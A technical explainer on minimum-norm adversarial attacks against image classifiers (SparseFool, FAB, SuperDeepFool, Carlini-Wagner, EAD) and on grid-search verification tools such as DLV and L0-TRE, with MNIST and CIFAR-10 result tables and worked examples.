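For a neural network, SparseFool first runs ordinary L2 DeepFool to find a point near the boundary. It measures the slopes there, treats the boundary as flat, and changes entries in order of steepness until the image reaches this flat boundary. If the label hasn't changed, the attack starts again from the new image. Its one setting, λ, moves the target beyond the boundary. With a larger λ, the attack is faster and more likely to succeed but changes more pixels.

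Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA on a GTX Titan X graphics processor.

| Network | Median pixels changed, SparseFool | Median pixels changed, JSMA | Time per image, SparseFool | Time per image, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% | 4.85% | 0.14 s | 0.66 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.34 s | 6.28 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1.27% | 3.91% | 0.69 s | 8.73 s |

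On MNIST, these medians amount to about 13 pixels for SparseFool and 38 for JSMA. JSMA was at a disadvantage because it steered each image toward a randomly chosen class, even though any wrong label counted as a success. SparseFool could move toward the nearest class.

SparseFool also changes many more pixels than the true L0 minimum, because it solves the easier L1 problem on a flat approximation of the class boundary. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compared it with their own CornerSearch, which sets individual pixels to extreme values and then tries combinations of the most effective changes. SparseFool changed a median of 12 pixels on both datasets, while CornerSearch changed a median of 7 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. CornerSearch failed on 2.6% of MNIST images and 0.4% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas SparseFool always succeeded, but so few failures could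 not explain the sixfold difference between medians on CIFAR-10.

### FAB: staying close to the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but uses the original image to guide every step. Croce and Hein (2019) designed versions for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

At each step, FAB finds two points on the approximate boundary: the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two:

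next image = (1 − α) · (point nearest the current image) + α · (point nearest the original).

The weight α is the current image's distance to the approximate boundary divided by the sum of the current and original images' distances to it, capped at 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. DeepFool corresponds to α = 0. A small α matters because the linear approximation is computed at the current image and may be wrong near the original. FAB also extends each step by 5% to help it cross the boundary.

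FAB accounts for the valid pixel range when it finds these points. In the linear example with the second entry at 0.1, DeepFool's L2 step would be (−0.12, −0.16). Clipping changes this to (−0.12, −0.10), which leaves the score at 0.24 and the label unchanged. Reaching the nearest valid point on the boundary requires a change of (−0.20, −0.10), which FAB's projection finds directly.

When FAB crosses the boundary, it records the adversarial example, shrinks the change by 10% and continues. After 100 iterations, it searches the line between the original and its best example for a closer adversarial example. It can also restart from random points near the original.

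Croce and Hein compared the mean L2 distances on three networks for each dataset. Two of the three had been trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), with changes limited in either L∞ or L2.

| Training | MNIST, DeepFool | MNIST, FAB | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 4.95 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 3.10 | 2.24 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

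These means include only successful attacks. The CW L2 attack also found closer examples than DeepFool on all six networks.

DeepFool's largest error was on the MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training. With changes of up to 2.0 in L2, DeepFool left the network with 91.6% accuracy on the first 500 test images. A single run of FAB reduced accuracy to 15.6%, and 100 restarts reduced it to 0.2%.

The restarts take a long time. Attacking 1,000 images with 100 restarts took 1,613 seconds on MNIST and 12,093 seconds on CIFAR-10, and ten restarts took about a tenth as long. The extra runs made little difference on the ordinary MNIST network. At an L2 distance of 1.0, accuracy was 47.0% after one run and 46.2% after 100 restarts, compared with 58.6% for DeepFool.

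FAB also works when a network's logits are unusually large. Multiplying every logit by the same number multiplies the gaps and the slopes equally, so the estimated distance to the boundary doesn't change. Large logits can cause attacks that use softmax probabilities to fail. On one CIFAR-10 network, projected gradient descent with a softmax-based loss left 90.2% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. With the same step size, it left 12.9% after the logits were divided by a million. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

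### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's change each time DeepFool reaches the boundary. It measures the gradient w at that point, with r as the total change so far, and keeps only the part of r that points along w:

new r = (r·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

This shortens the change and often moves the image back to the original class. SuperDeepFool then runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the process until the classifier mislabels a corrected image.

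In the earlier two-pixel example, DeepFool reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0), where the gradient is (−2, −4), so both pixels now affect the score. The correction moves the image to (0.1, 0.2). This image still has its original label, so DeepFool runs again and crosses the boundary at about (0.27, 0.24). A second correction gives (0.31, 0.17), which has the wrong label at a distance of 0.351. The minimum distance is 0.342, so the two corrections reduce the excess over the minimum from 46% to about 3%.

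Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried correcting the direction before DeepFool reached the boundary. On a small CIFAR-10 network, one correction after every DeepFool step gave a median L2 distance of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for DeepFool alone. Waiting to correct until DeepFool had crossed the boundary gave 0.10, but needed 32 gradient computations, compared with 14 for DeepFool alone.

The improvement was larger on WRN-28-10, where DeepFool's median was 0.26 and SuperDeepFool's was 0.09. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because DeepFool's median was 0.19 in the team's separate test of moving back along the line. SuperDeepFool used 25 gradient computations per image, while FAB used 100 and reached a median of 0.11.

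On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of images at a median distance of 5.31. SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them at a median distance of 1.37, using 52 gradient computations, only nine more than DeepFool. ALMA, another minimum-norm attack, found closer examples, at a median distance of 1.26, but used 1,000 gradient computations.

SuperDeepFool is still not guaranteed to find the minimum. The perturbation that reaches the nearest boundary point must meet the boundary at a right angle, but perturbations that reach points farther away can do so too. The user also can't choose the number of gradient computations in advance, because stopping early may leave SuperDeepFool without an adversarial example.

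These differences can change what researchers conclude about a network's design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. DeepFool's median distance rose from 0.40 without pooling to 0.90 with it, which suggests pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. But SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21.

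## Carlini and Wagner: minimising distance and misclassification loss together

DeepFool steps towards its estimate of the nearest boundary and usually reaches the boundary in fewer than three steps. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks take thousands of steps on each image, each balancing the size of the change against progress towards the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner presented three versions, all targeted, for L2, L0 and L∞ at the 2017 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and the L∞ attack shares most of the L2 attack's components.

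### The L2 objective

For an image x and a target class t, the L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ), with x + δ kept in [0,1]^d,

where m is a loss built from the logits:

m(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. If the correct class has the highest logit, 5, and the target has 3, this loss is 2. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal, which is where the label changes. The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to distance.

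κ controls how far the search goes past the boundary. With κ = 0, the loss can't fall below zero, so once the target class leads, only the distance term matters and the search moves back towards the original image. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target leads every other class by 5. This gives a more confident misclassification at a greater distance, so distances from runs with different κ aren't comparable.

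Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distance, and raised it to test whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. Between two MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20.

### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table includes three, which are enough to show the pattern. Each cell gives the mean distortion of the successful attacks, then the success rate.

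| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

Against the hardest target, 82% of attacks using the probability margin failed. Its average of 2.93 appears to be the best, but it covers only the attacks that succeeded.

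Probabilities work badly because they barely change near the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about 2^-20 (roughly one millionth) at the original and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. But the target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images, so a single c can suit the whole search.

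The paper extends this explanation to cross-entropy and calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, but its table doesn't support this. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the target's probability, whose slope doesn't vanish when the probability is small, and the attack succeeded every time with this loss.

The figures in this table are probably squared distances, although the paper labels them as L2 distortion. The square roots of the first row are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the paper's final comparison. If the figures are squared, the hardest target is about twice as far away as the easiest, rather than three times as far, which is the ratio of the raw figures.

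### What happens when c is too low or too high

In a made-up image with two black pixels, u and v, the target class's logit is 2 below the highest. Brightening u closes this gap by 4 per unit, while brightening v closes it by only 0.1. The nearest adversarial example therefore has u at about 0.5 and v almost unchanged.

The distance term pulls each pixel toward its original value in proportion to twice the pixel's change, while the misclassification loss pushes it away in proportion to c times the loss's slope with respect to that pixel, which gives 4c for u and 0.1c for v.

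| c | What the pixels do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The forces on u balance at 0.2 | The target still trails by 1.2, so the label stays the same |
| 0.3 | u reaches 0.5 and v stops near 0.015 | An adversarial example at distance 0.50 |
| 100 | Both rise together to about 0.49 | A first adversarial example at distance 0.69 |

The last row depends on the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each entry's step by the size of its recent gradients. So while the loss dominates, u and v move at about the same speed, even though v hardly helps change the label. Once the label has changed, the distance term can pull v back down. On a real network, though, the search may have reached a different part of the boundary by then and may settle there.

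On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a distance within 5% of the best available from any c, and in 98% of cases, within 30%.

In Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), the search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, testing nine values in total. If the smallest workable value were 0.6, the code would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.775, 0.663, 0.606 and 0.578. Each run starts again from the original image, and the attack returns the closest adversarial example from any step of any run.

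### Keeping the pixels in range

The attack doesn't adjust the pixels directly. It adjusts a list of unrestricted numbers w and computes the image from them:

x + δ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function maps any number w to a value between −1 and 1, which the attack rescales to a pixel brightness between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a brightness of 0.5, while 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02.

Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler methods. Clipping the pixels after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the loss creates flat spots. For example, a pixel that has overshot to 1.3 counts as 1.0, so its gradient is zero even though lowering it would help. With the logit margin and random targets, clipping after each step did slightly better than tanh in the test above (3.41 against 3.47), and clipping inside the loss did worse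 (4.11). The choice of loss mattered more than the choice among these three methods.

Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam found equally good examples, but Adam found them much sooner. Even with Adam, the tanh formula probably slows the search on MNIST, where most pixels are black. A brightness of exactly 0 would require w = −∞, so the code starts a black pixel at about −7.6. At the default setting, Adam changes w by roughly 0.01 per step, so a black pixel probably takes hundreds of steps to turn visibly grey.

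The descent can still get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart it from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### The L0 attack: freezing pixels

Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly, because the count of changed pixels jumps by whole numbers and has no useful slope. The L0 attack therefore works by elimination:

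1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. Find the pixel that contributed least to the misclassification, and freeze it at its original value.
3. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last adversarial example.

A pixel's contribution is the size of its change multiplied by the slope of the loss at that pixel. Suppose three pixels changed by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss has slopes of 0.1, 2 and 1.5 there. Their contributions are 0.06, 0.2 and 0.45. The attack freezes the first pixel because it contributes least, even though it changed the most. Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler method of freezing the pixel with the smallest change made the final L0 distance 1.5 times as large.

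The CW L0 attack never unfreezes a pixel, just as JSMA never restores one it has changed, so it can end with a set of pixels that it can't shrink any further even though a smaller set exists elsewhere in the image.

Carlini's released code, *l0_attack.py* (2016), takes a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe. It can freeze several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels still changed. The limit is six pixels when 400 are still changed, and one when eleven or fewer are.

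### The L∞ attack: a falling threshold

L∞ causes a different problem. Only the largest change counts, so the gradient of the distance term affects only one entry. If two entries have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, descent lowers the first while the second grows. The second is then larger, so the next step lowers it while the first grows, and the search can go back and forth without making progress.

Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

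c · m(x + δ) + Σ_i max(δ_i − τ, 0).

With τ at 0.45, the two entries incur penalties of 0.05 and 0.04, so descent lowers both. (The printed formula penalises only increases in brightness, so a working version has to use the absolute change.) The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from its current solution. It stops when it can't get every change below τ.

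It takes about 20 reductions to get from 1 to 0.13, the average distance for the easiest target on MNIST. CIFAR-10 takes about 45, because its adversarial examples are about 0.009 from the original images.

### Where the runtime comes from

Each step of the L2 attack needs one forward and one backward pass, which count as two queries. The settings in Carlini's L2 file specify nine values of c and 10,000 steps for each, so attacking one image with one target takes 180,000 queries. Attacking all nine wrong classes takes 1.62 million queries. On a ten-class network, DeepFool needs about 33 queries for three steps, if each step takes one forward pass and ten backward passes.

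The total number of steps depends heavily on who runs the attack. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used 1,000 steps per value of c. A later reimplementation, *carlini wagner* in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, also cuts the number of values to five by default.

| Settings for the L2 attack | Values of c | Steps per value | Queries per image and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's test of loss functions | 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
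| L2 code file | 9 | 10,000 | 180,000 |
| EAD tests | 9 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Later reimplementation | 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These are maximums, because an optional setting ends a run when the total loss stops improving. It is off in the L2 file above and on in the reimplementation. Many of the steps also add little. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and they ran 10,000 for completeness. According to Carlini's *nn robust attacks* (2016), the page that accompanies the code, every setting trades strength against speed. The name "CW L2" alone therefore doesn't specify how much computation an attack used.

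The L0 code uses its queries differently. It starts with c at 0.001, doubles it each time 1,000 steps fail, up to a limit of 2 million, and never lowers it. The attack normally ends only after all 31 values in that range have failed, which takes 31,000 steps, or 62,000 queries, on top of the successful rounds. If the last success came at a c of about 1, roughly 21,000 of those steps come after the attack has found its answer.

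Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact running times because, they argued, an unfair comparison is worse than none. They had programmed their L2 attack and the fast gradient sign method to process hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which made the L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. They had not done this for JSMA or their own L0 and L∞ attacks.

Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 attack was roughly 2 to 10 times slower than their sped-up JSMA. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

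A few minutes hardly matters when attacking one image, but it does when training needs fresh adversarial examples for thousands of images at a time. For this reason, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) describes CW as impractical for adversarial training.

### The 2017 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They trained one convolutional network for MNIST, which reached 99.5% accuracy, and a slightly wider one for CIFAR-10, which reached 80%. The best CIFAR-10 networks of the time reached about 95%, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to use the same design as the inventors of defensive distillation.

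The paper names its cases from the attacker's point of view. The best case is the easiest target, the worst case is the hardest, and the average case is a single random target, not an average over all nine.

Carlini and Wagner used the CleverHans version of JSMA and wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the two gradient sign attacks. The iterative gradient sign method takes many small steps and clips the total change to ε. For both gradient sign attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. This is fairer than using a single ε for all images, as the DeepFool paper did.

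The table gives mean distances, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Distance and attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: CW | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0: JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| L0: JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| L2: CW | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
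| L2: DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| L∞: CW | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞: fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| L∞: iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The L0 result on MNIST is the clearest because each MNIST pixel has only one value, which leaves no doubt about how to count changed pixels. JSMA changed at least twice as many pixels as CW for the easiest target and three times as many for the hardest.

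The CIFAR-10 comparison is somewhat uncertain. Carlini and Wagner say they evaluated JSMA both by counting whole pixels and by counting each colour value separately, but their table has one number per attack and no label to show which count it uses. Their code counts whole pixels by default. If CW's 5.9 is a count of pixels and JSMA's 20 is a count of colour values, the two could be nearly equal, because 5.9 pixels have 17.7 colour values. For the hardest target, CW would still change about half as many colour values as JSMA (at most 72 against 150).

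DeepFool's mean L2 distance was 55% higher than CW's on MNIST and five times as high on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap looks too large to be typical. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, DeepFool's mean was only a third higher than FAB's, and FAB is a much stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner's network, or their own version of DeepFool, may account for some of the difference.

The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 are also lower than they should be, because the network already misclassified about 20% of the images and the paper counts each as a change of zero. Leaving them out would raise CW's mean L2 distance from 0.17 to about 0.21. Chen and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, on a network of the same design, and got 0.209.

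In L∞, CW has little advantage over the iterative gradient sign method, which also succeeded every time. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the iterative method even found closer examples, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, contrary to the abstract's claim that the CW attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The difference is about a third of one brightness level in a stored image, too small to matter much. The fast gradient sign method did much worse as the targets got harder, and reached the hardest target on 1% of CIFAR-10 images and no MNIST images.

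The gap between easy and hard targets depends on the attack as well as the network. On MNIST, CW L2 moved the image about twice as far to reach the hardest target as to reach the easiest, whereas JSMA-Z changed nine times as many pixels.

### Distances on distilled networks

Defensive distillation makes a network's logits about 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the mean sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The larger logits stop attacks that use the softmax probabilities, such as JSMA-F, because the gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For the CW loss, multiplying every logit by 100 is equivalent to multiplying c by 100, so the search over c can compensate.

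All three CW attacks succeeded on every image, and the paper concludes that distillation adds almost no protection. Distillation did increase the distances, however. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance for a random target rose 25%, from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and for the easiest target it roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36. These changes to the images are still tiny, so the defence fails in practice, but the success rate alone, at 100% with and without distillation, would not show the increase.

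### EAD: adding an L1 term

The Elastic-Net Attack (EAD) of Chen and colleagues keeps the CW loss and adds the L1 distance to the quantity it minimises:

c · m(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

With β = 0, this is the CW L2 objective. A larger β favours changing fewer entries, because the L1 penalty shrinks more slowly than the squared penalty as a change gets smaller. Changing an entry by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the L1 distance but only 0.0001 to the squared term.

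Adding the L1 term to the CW attack barely reduces the L1 distance. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 and kept the tanh formula, the mean L1 distance for random MNIST targets fell from 22.46 to 22.27. They suggest that gradient descent handles the L1 penalty inefficiently because the penalty has a corner at zero, where it has no gradient.

EAD drops tanh and adds a shrinking step instead. After each gradient step on the other two terms, it moves each entry closer to its original value by β, or resets the entry to that value if it had changed by β or less. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.05, 0.008 and −0.03 become 0.04, 0 and −0.02. EAD then clips the result to the valid range. With this method, the same increase in β cut the L1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56.

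EAD's search finds many adversarial examples, and it can return either the one with the lowest combined distance (the elastic-net rule) or the one with the lowest L1 distance (the L1 rule). Chen and colleagues tested both rules with β = 0.001 on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, with random targets. They compared EAD with CW L2 and an L1 version of the iterative gradient method. The attacks in all four rows below had 100% success rates.

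| Attack | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2 | 22.46 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 8.18 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.170 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 | 32.94 | 2.61 | 0.59 | 17.53 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

On MNIST, the elastic-net rule reduced the L1 distance by 23% and increased the L2 distance by less than 2%. On CIFAR-10, the L1 rule more than halved the L1 distance, but its L2 distance was 56% higher than CW's and its L∞ distance was almost four times as high. The iterative method did worse than EAD in L1 distance even though it had 10,000 gradients per image, slightly more than the 9,000 for EAD and CW.

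Beyond some point, more shrinking increases the distance instead of reducing it. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 under the L1 rule increased the mean L1 distance from 5.15 to 6.57.

EAD's examples also transferred better from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one. At the best κ for each attack, 98.6% of EAD's examples fooled the distilled network, compared with 87.4% of CW's. For the hardest targets, the rates were 87% for EAD and 30.5% for CW.

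Chen and colleagues used the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner but reported larger distances for CW. For random targets, their mean L2 distance was 1.97 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 1.76 and 0.33. The two papers used different images and random targets, and probably different numbers of steps. The same attack can therefore look 12% to 19% worse in one paper than in another. This gap is larger than the one between CW and EAD's elastic-net rule in L2 on MNIST.

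## DLV and other search and verification tools

The attacks described so far give only upper bounds on the smallest adversarial change. DLV, SafeCV, DeepGame and L0-TRE also look for adversarial examples, but they search systematically. Under certain assumptions, if they find no adversarial example, then none exists in the region they searched.

These tools try to estimate the largest distance from an image within which no adversarial example exists. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) calls this distance the maximum safe radius. A proof that every image within a distance of 1.5 gets the same label as the original gives a lower bound of 1.5 on the radius. In L0, where distances are whole numbers, the radius is one less than the smallest number of pixels that can change the label. If no single pixel is enough but some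 pair is, the radius is 1.

Verification tools get such a proof in two main ways. DLV and its successors replace the infinitely many images around the original with a finite grid and search that. Exact solvers such as Reluplex turn the network into a set of equations and cover every image in the region, including those between grid points. Ruan and colleagues note that grid searches, unlike the exact solvers of the time, can run on large networks, but that the number of cases they must check grows very quickly.

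### DLV: checking a grid of small changes

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) introduced DLV (Deep Learning Verification) in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The user chooses a region around the image in which every image should have the same label, such as all images within a certain L2 distance. The user also chooses a set of small changes, called manipulations, such as brightening a pixel by one step. DLV applies manipulations one after another, checking the label after each one, until the image leaves the region. Huang and colleagues call this sequence a ladder. The possible ladders form a tree, and DLV reports the image as safe if the label never changes anywhere in the tree.

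When DLV picks the manipulations itself, each one moves some of the chosen pixels up or down by a fixed step. With two pixels and a region that extends two steps in each direction, each pixel can take five values, so there are 25 images to check. Ten pixels give about 9.8 million images, and all 784 pixels of an MNIST image give about 10^548.

A grid also leaves gaps, so a network might label an image correctly when a pixel is at 0.5 or 0.6 but wrongly at 0.55. Huang and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires minimal manipulations, steps so small that any change of label between the start and the end shows up at one of those two points. If every step is minimal, searching the whole tree finds an adversarial example in the region whenever one exists. DLV can miss an adversarial example and declare the region safe if some steps are too large.

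Each entry in a stored image has only 256 levels, so the smallest step is one level. A search in steps of that size would check every stored image, but an MNIST image has about 10^1888 possible versions. Huang and colleagues call such a search impractical, and add that determining whether a set of larger steps is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. The user therefore can't normally confirm that the guarantee applies to a particular run.

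This may be why descriptions of DLV disagree. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists a guarantee of finding any misclassification among DLV's key features. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, classes DLV's approach as incomplete, meaning it can't decide every case however long it runs.

### Moving the search into the hidden layers

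DLV can also search the network's hidden layers. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Huang and colleagues chose to work with hidden layers because researchers think that deeper layers gradually make the classes easier to separate, until a linear classifier can do it.

The search can start at any layer and works towards the output:

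1. Choose a region around the image's activations in the current layer.
2. Choose manipulations fine enough that a sequence of them can reproduce each manipulation from the layer before.
3. Search the ladders for a change of label.
4. If the label never changes, move to the next layer and repeat.

The second step is refinement. For example, if brightening a pixel by one step raises an activation in the next layer from 1.0 to 1.6, and DLV searches that layer in steps of 0.2, it also checks 1.2 and 1.4, which the search over pixels skipped. Huang and colleagues prove that if the deeper layer's manipulations refine the shallower layer's in this way, safety in the deeper layer implies safety in the shallower one. DLV finds suitable regions and steps with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

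When DLV finds hidden-layer activations that lead to a wrong label, it still needs an image that produces them to have an adversarial example. The region around the original image may not contain one.

Huang and colleagues also took several shortcuts that make the search practical but weaken the proof. Exact refinement led to steps so small that the search took far too long, so DLV refines only to a set precision. It also varies only the activations furthest from the layer's average, because changing them seems more likely to change the label. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so this would favour the white strokes of the digit. A "safe" result then doesn't rule out adversarial examples that change the other pixels.

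Another shortcut is to divide the chosen activations into small groups, called features, and assume the groups are independent. Thirty activations with two options each have about a billion combinations, but ten groups of three have only eight each, or 80 in total. The assumption fails when one pixel's effect depends on another, as in the two-pixel DeepFool example, where v had no effect until u changed. DLV can go through the features in one fixed order, which is often enough to find an adversarial example, or try every order, which may find a closer one.

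The DLV tool that Ruan and colleagues later tested could also use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries random sequences of changes and then spends more time on the first moves that led to the best results. It can find adversarial examples in trees much too large to search completely, but a failed search doesn't rule out adversarial examples in the branches it didn't visit. Ruan and colleagues limited DLV's search to 120 seconds, so in their tests DLV worked as an attack rather than a verifier.

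### SafeCV and DeepGame: the search as a game

SafeCV (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) chooses which pixels to change by analysing the image instead of the network's activations. It uses the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), a standard image-processing method that finds distinctive spots such as corners. SIFT doesn't need the network, so SafeCV can attack a black-box network, whose outputs are visible but whose parameters and gradients are not.

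SafeCV treats the search for adversarial changes as a turn-based game in which one player chooses a feature of the image and the other chooses how to change the pixels within it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore the possible moves, so it can identify which parts of the image matter before testing many changes to individual pixels.

DeepGame, by Wu and colleagues in the same year, uses a similar game to calculate bounds on the maximum safe radius. In its cooperative version, both players try to alter the label with the smallest change to the image, so perfect play leads to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Ruan and colleagues describe DeepGame as a tool with provable guarantees for L1, L2 and L∞. They adapted it to L0 for their tests, but ran only its search for upper bounds.

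SafeCV and DeepGame base their guarantees on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change, instead of on DLV's minimal steps. Suppose that at one grid image the correct class's confidence is 0.3 higher than any other class's, and that this lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance. The label then can't change within a distance of 0.15. If every image in the region is within 0.15 of a grid image with at least this lead, the whole region is safe.

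This condition is hard to meet when every pixel can change. In L2, the point furthest from a grid with spacing s is s/2 · √n away, where n is the number of pixels that can change. For n = 784, this distance is 14s, so the spacing would have to be about 0.011, which means more than 90 values per pixel. If only four pixels can change, a spacing of 0.15 would be enough.

The condition also gets harder to meet near a class boundary, because the lead shrinks towards zero there and the grid has to become ever finer. If the user sets the Lipschitz constant too low, the proof is invalid, and if they set it much too high, the grid is finer than necessary and the search takes longer.

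### L0-TRE: searching every small set of pixels

Ruan and colleagues avoid most of this growth by limiting how many pixels can change at once. Their tool, L0-TRE (Tensor-based Robustness Evaluation for the L0 Norm), starts with t = 1 and works as follows:

1. For every set of t pixels, try every combination of grid values while leaving all the other pixels alone.
2. For each set, keep the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the current label.
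3. Rank the sets by the size of this reduction.
4. Check the label for the top-ranked set. If it has changed, the maximum safe radius is t − 1. If it hasn't, t becomes the new lower bound.
5. To get an upper bound, apply the top-ranked set's changes, add the second set's, and continue until the label changes. Then undo any changes that turn out to be unnecessary.
6. Increase t by 1 and repeat.

For example, a network might be 90% confident in an image's label. Changing pixel A alone can reduce its confidence to 60%, pixel B to 70% and pixel C to 75%, but the label stays the same, so the lower bound is 1. L0-TRE next changes A, then A and B, then all three. If the label changes only at the last step, the upper bound is 3. If the label is still wrong after L0-TRE restores B, changing A and C is enough, and the upper bound falls to 2. The maximum safe radius is therefore 1, since no single-pixel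 change alters the label.

Like JSMA, L0-TRE changes the most promising pixels first. But it ranks them by the effect of changes it has tried instead of by gradients, and it can undo changes, which JSMA can't.

The drawback is that the number of sets grows roughly as n to the power t. The table uses four grid values per pixel, as Ruan and colleagues did when they measured robustness on MNIST.

| t | Sets, 14 × 14 image | Images to test | Sets, 28 × 28 image | Images to test |
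|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 | 306,936 | 4,910,976 |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | 79,089,920 | 80,007,984 | 5,120,510,976 |

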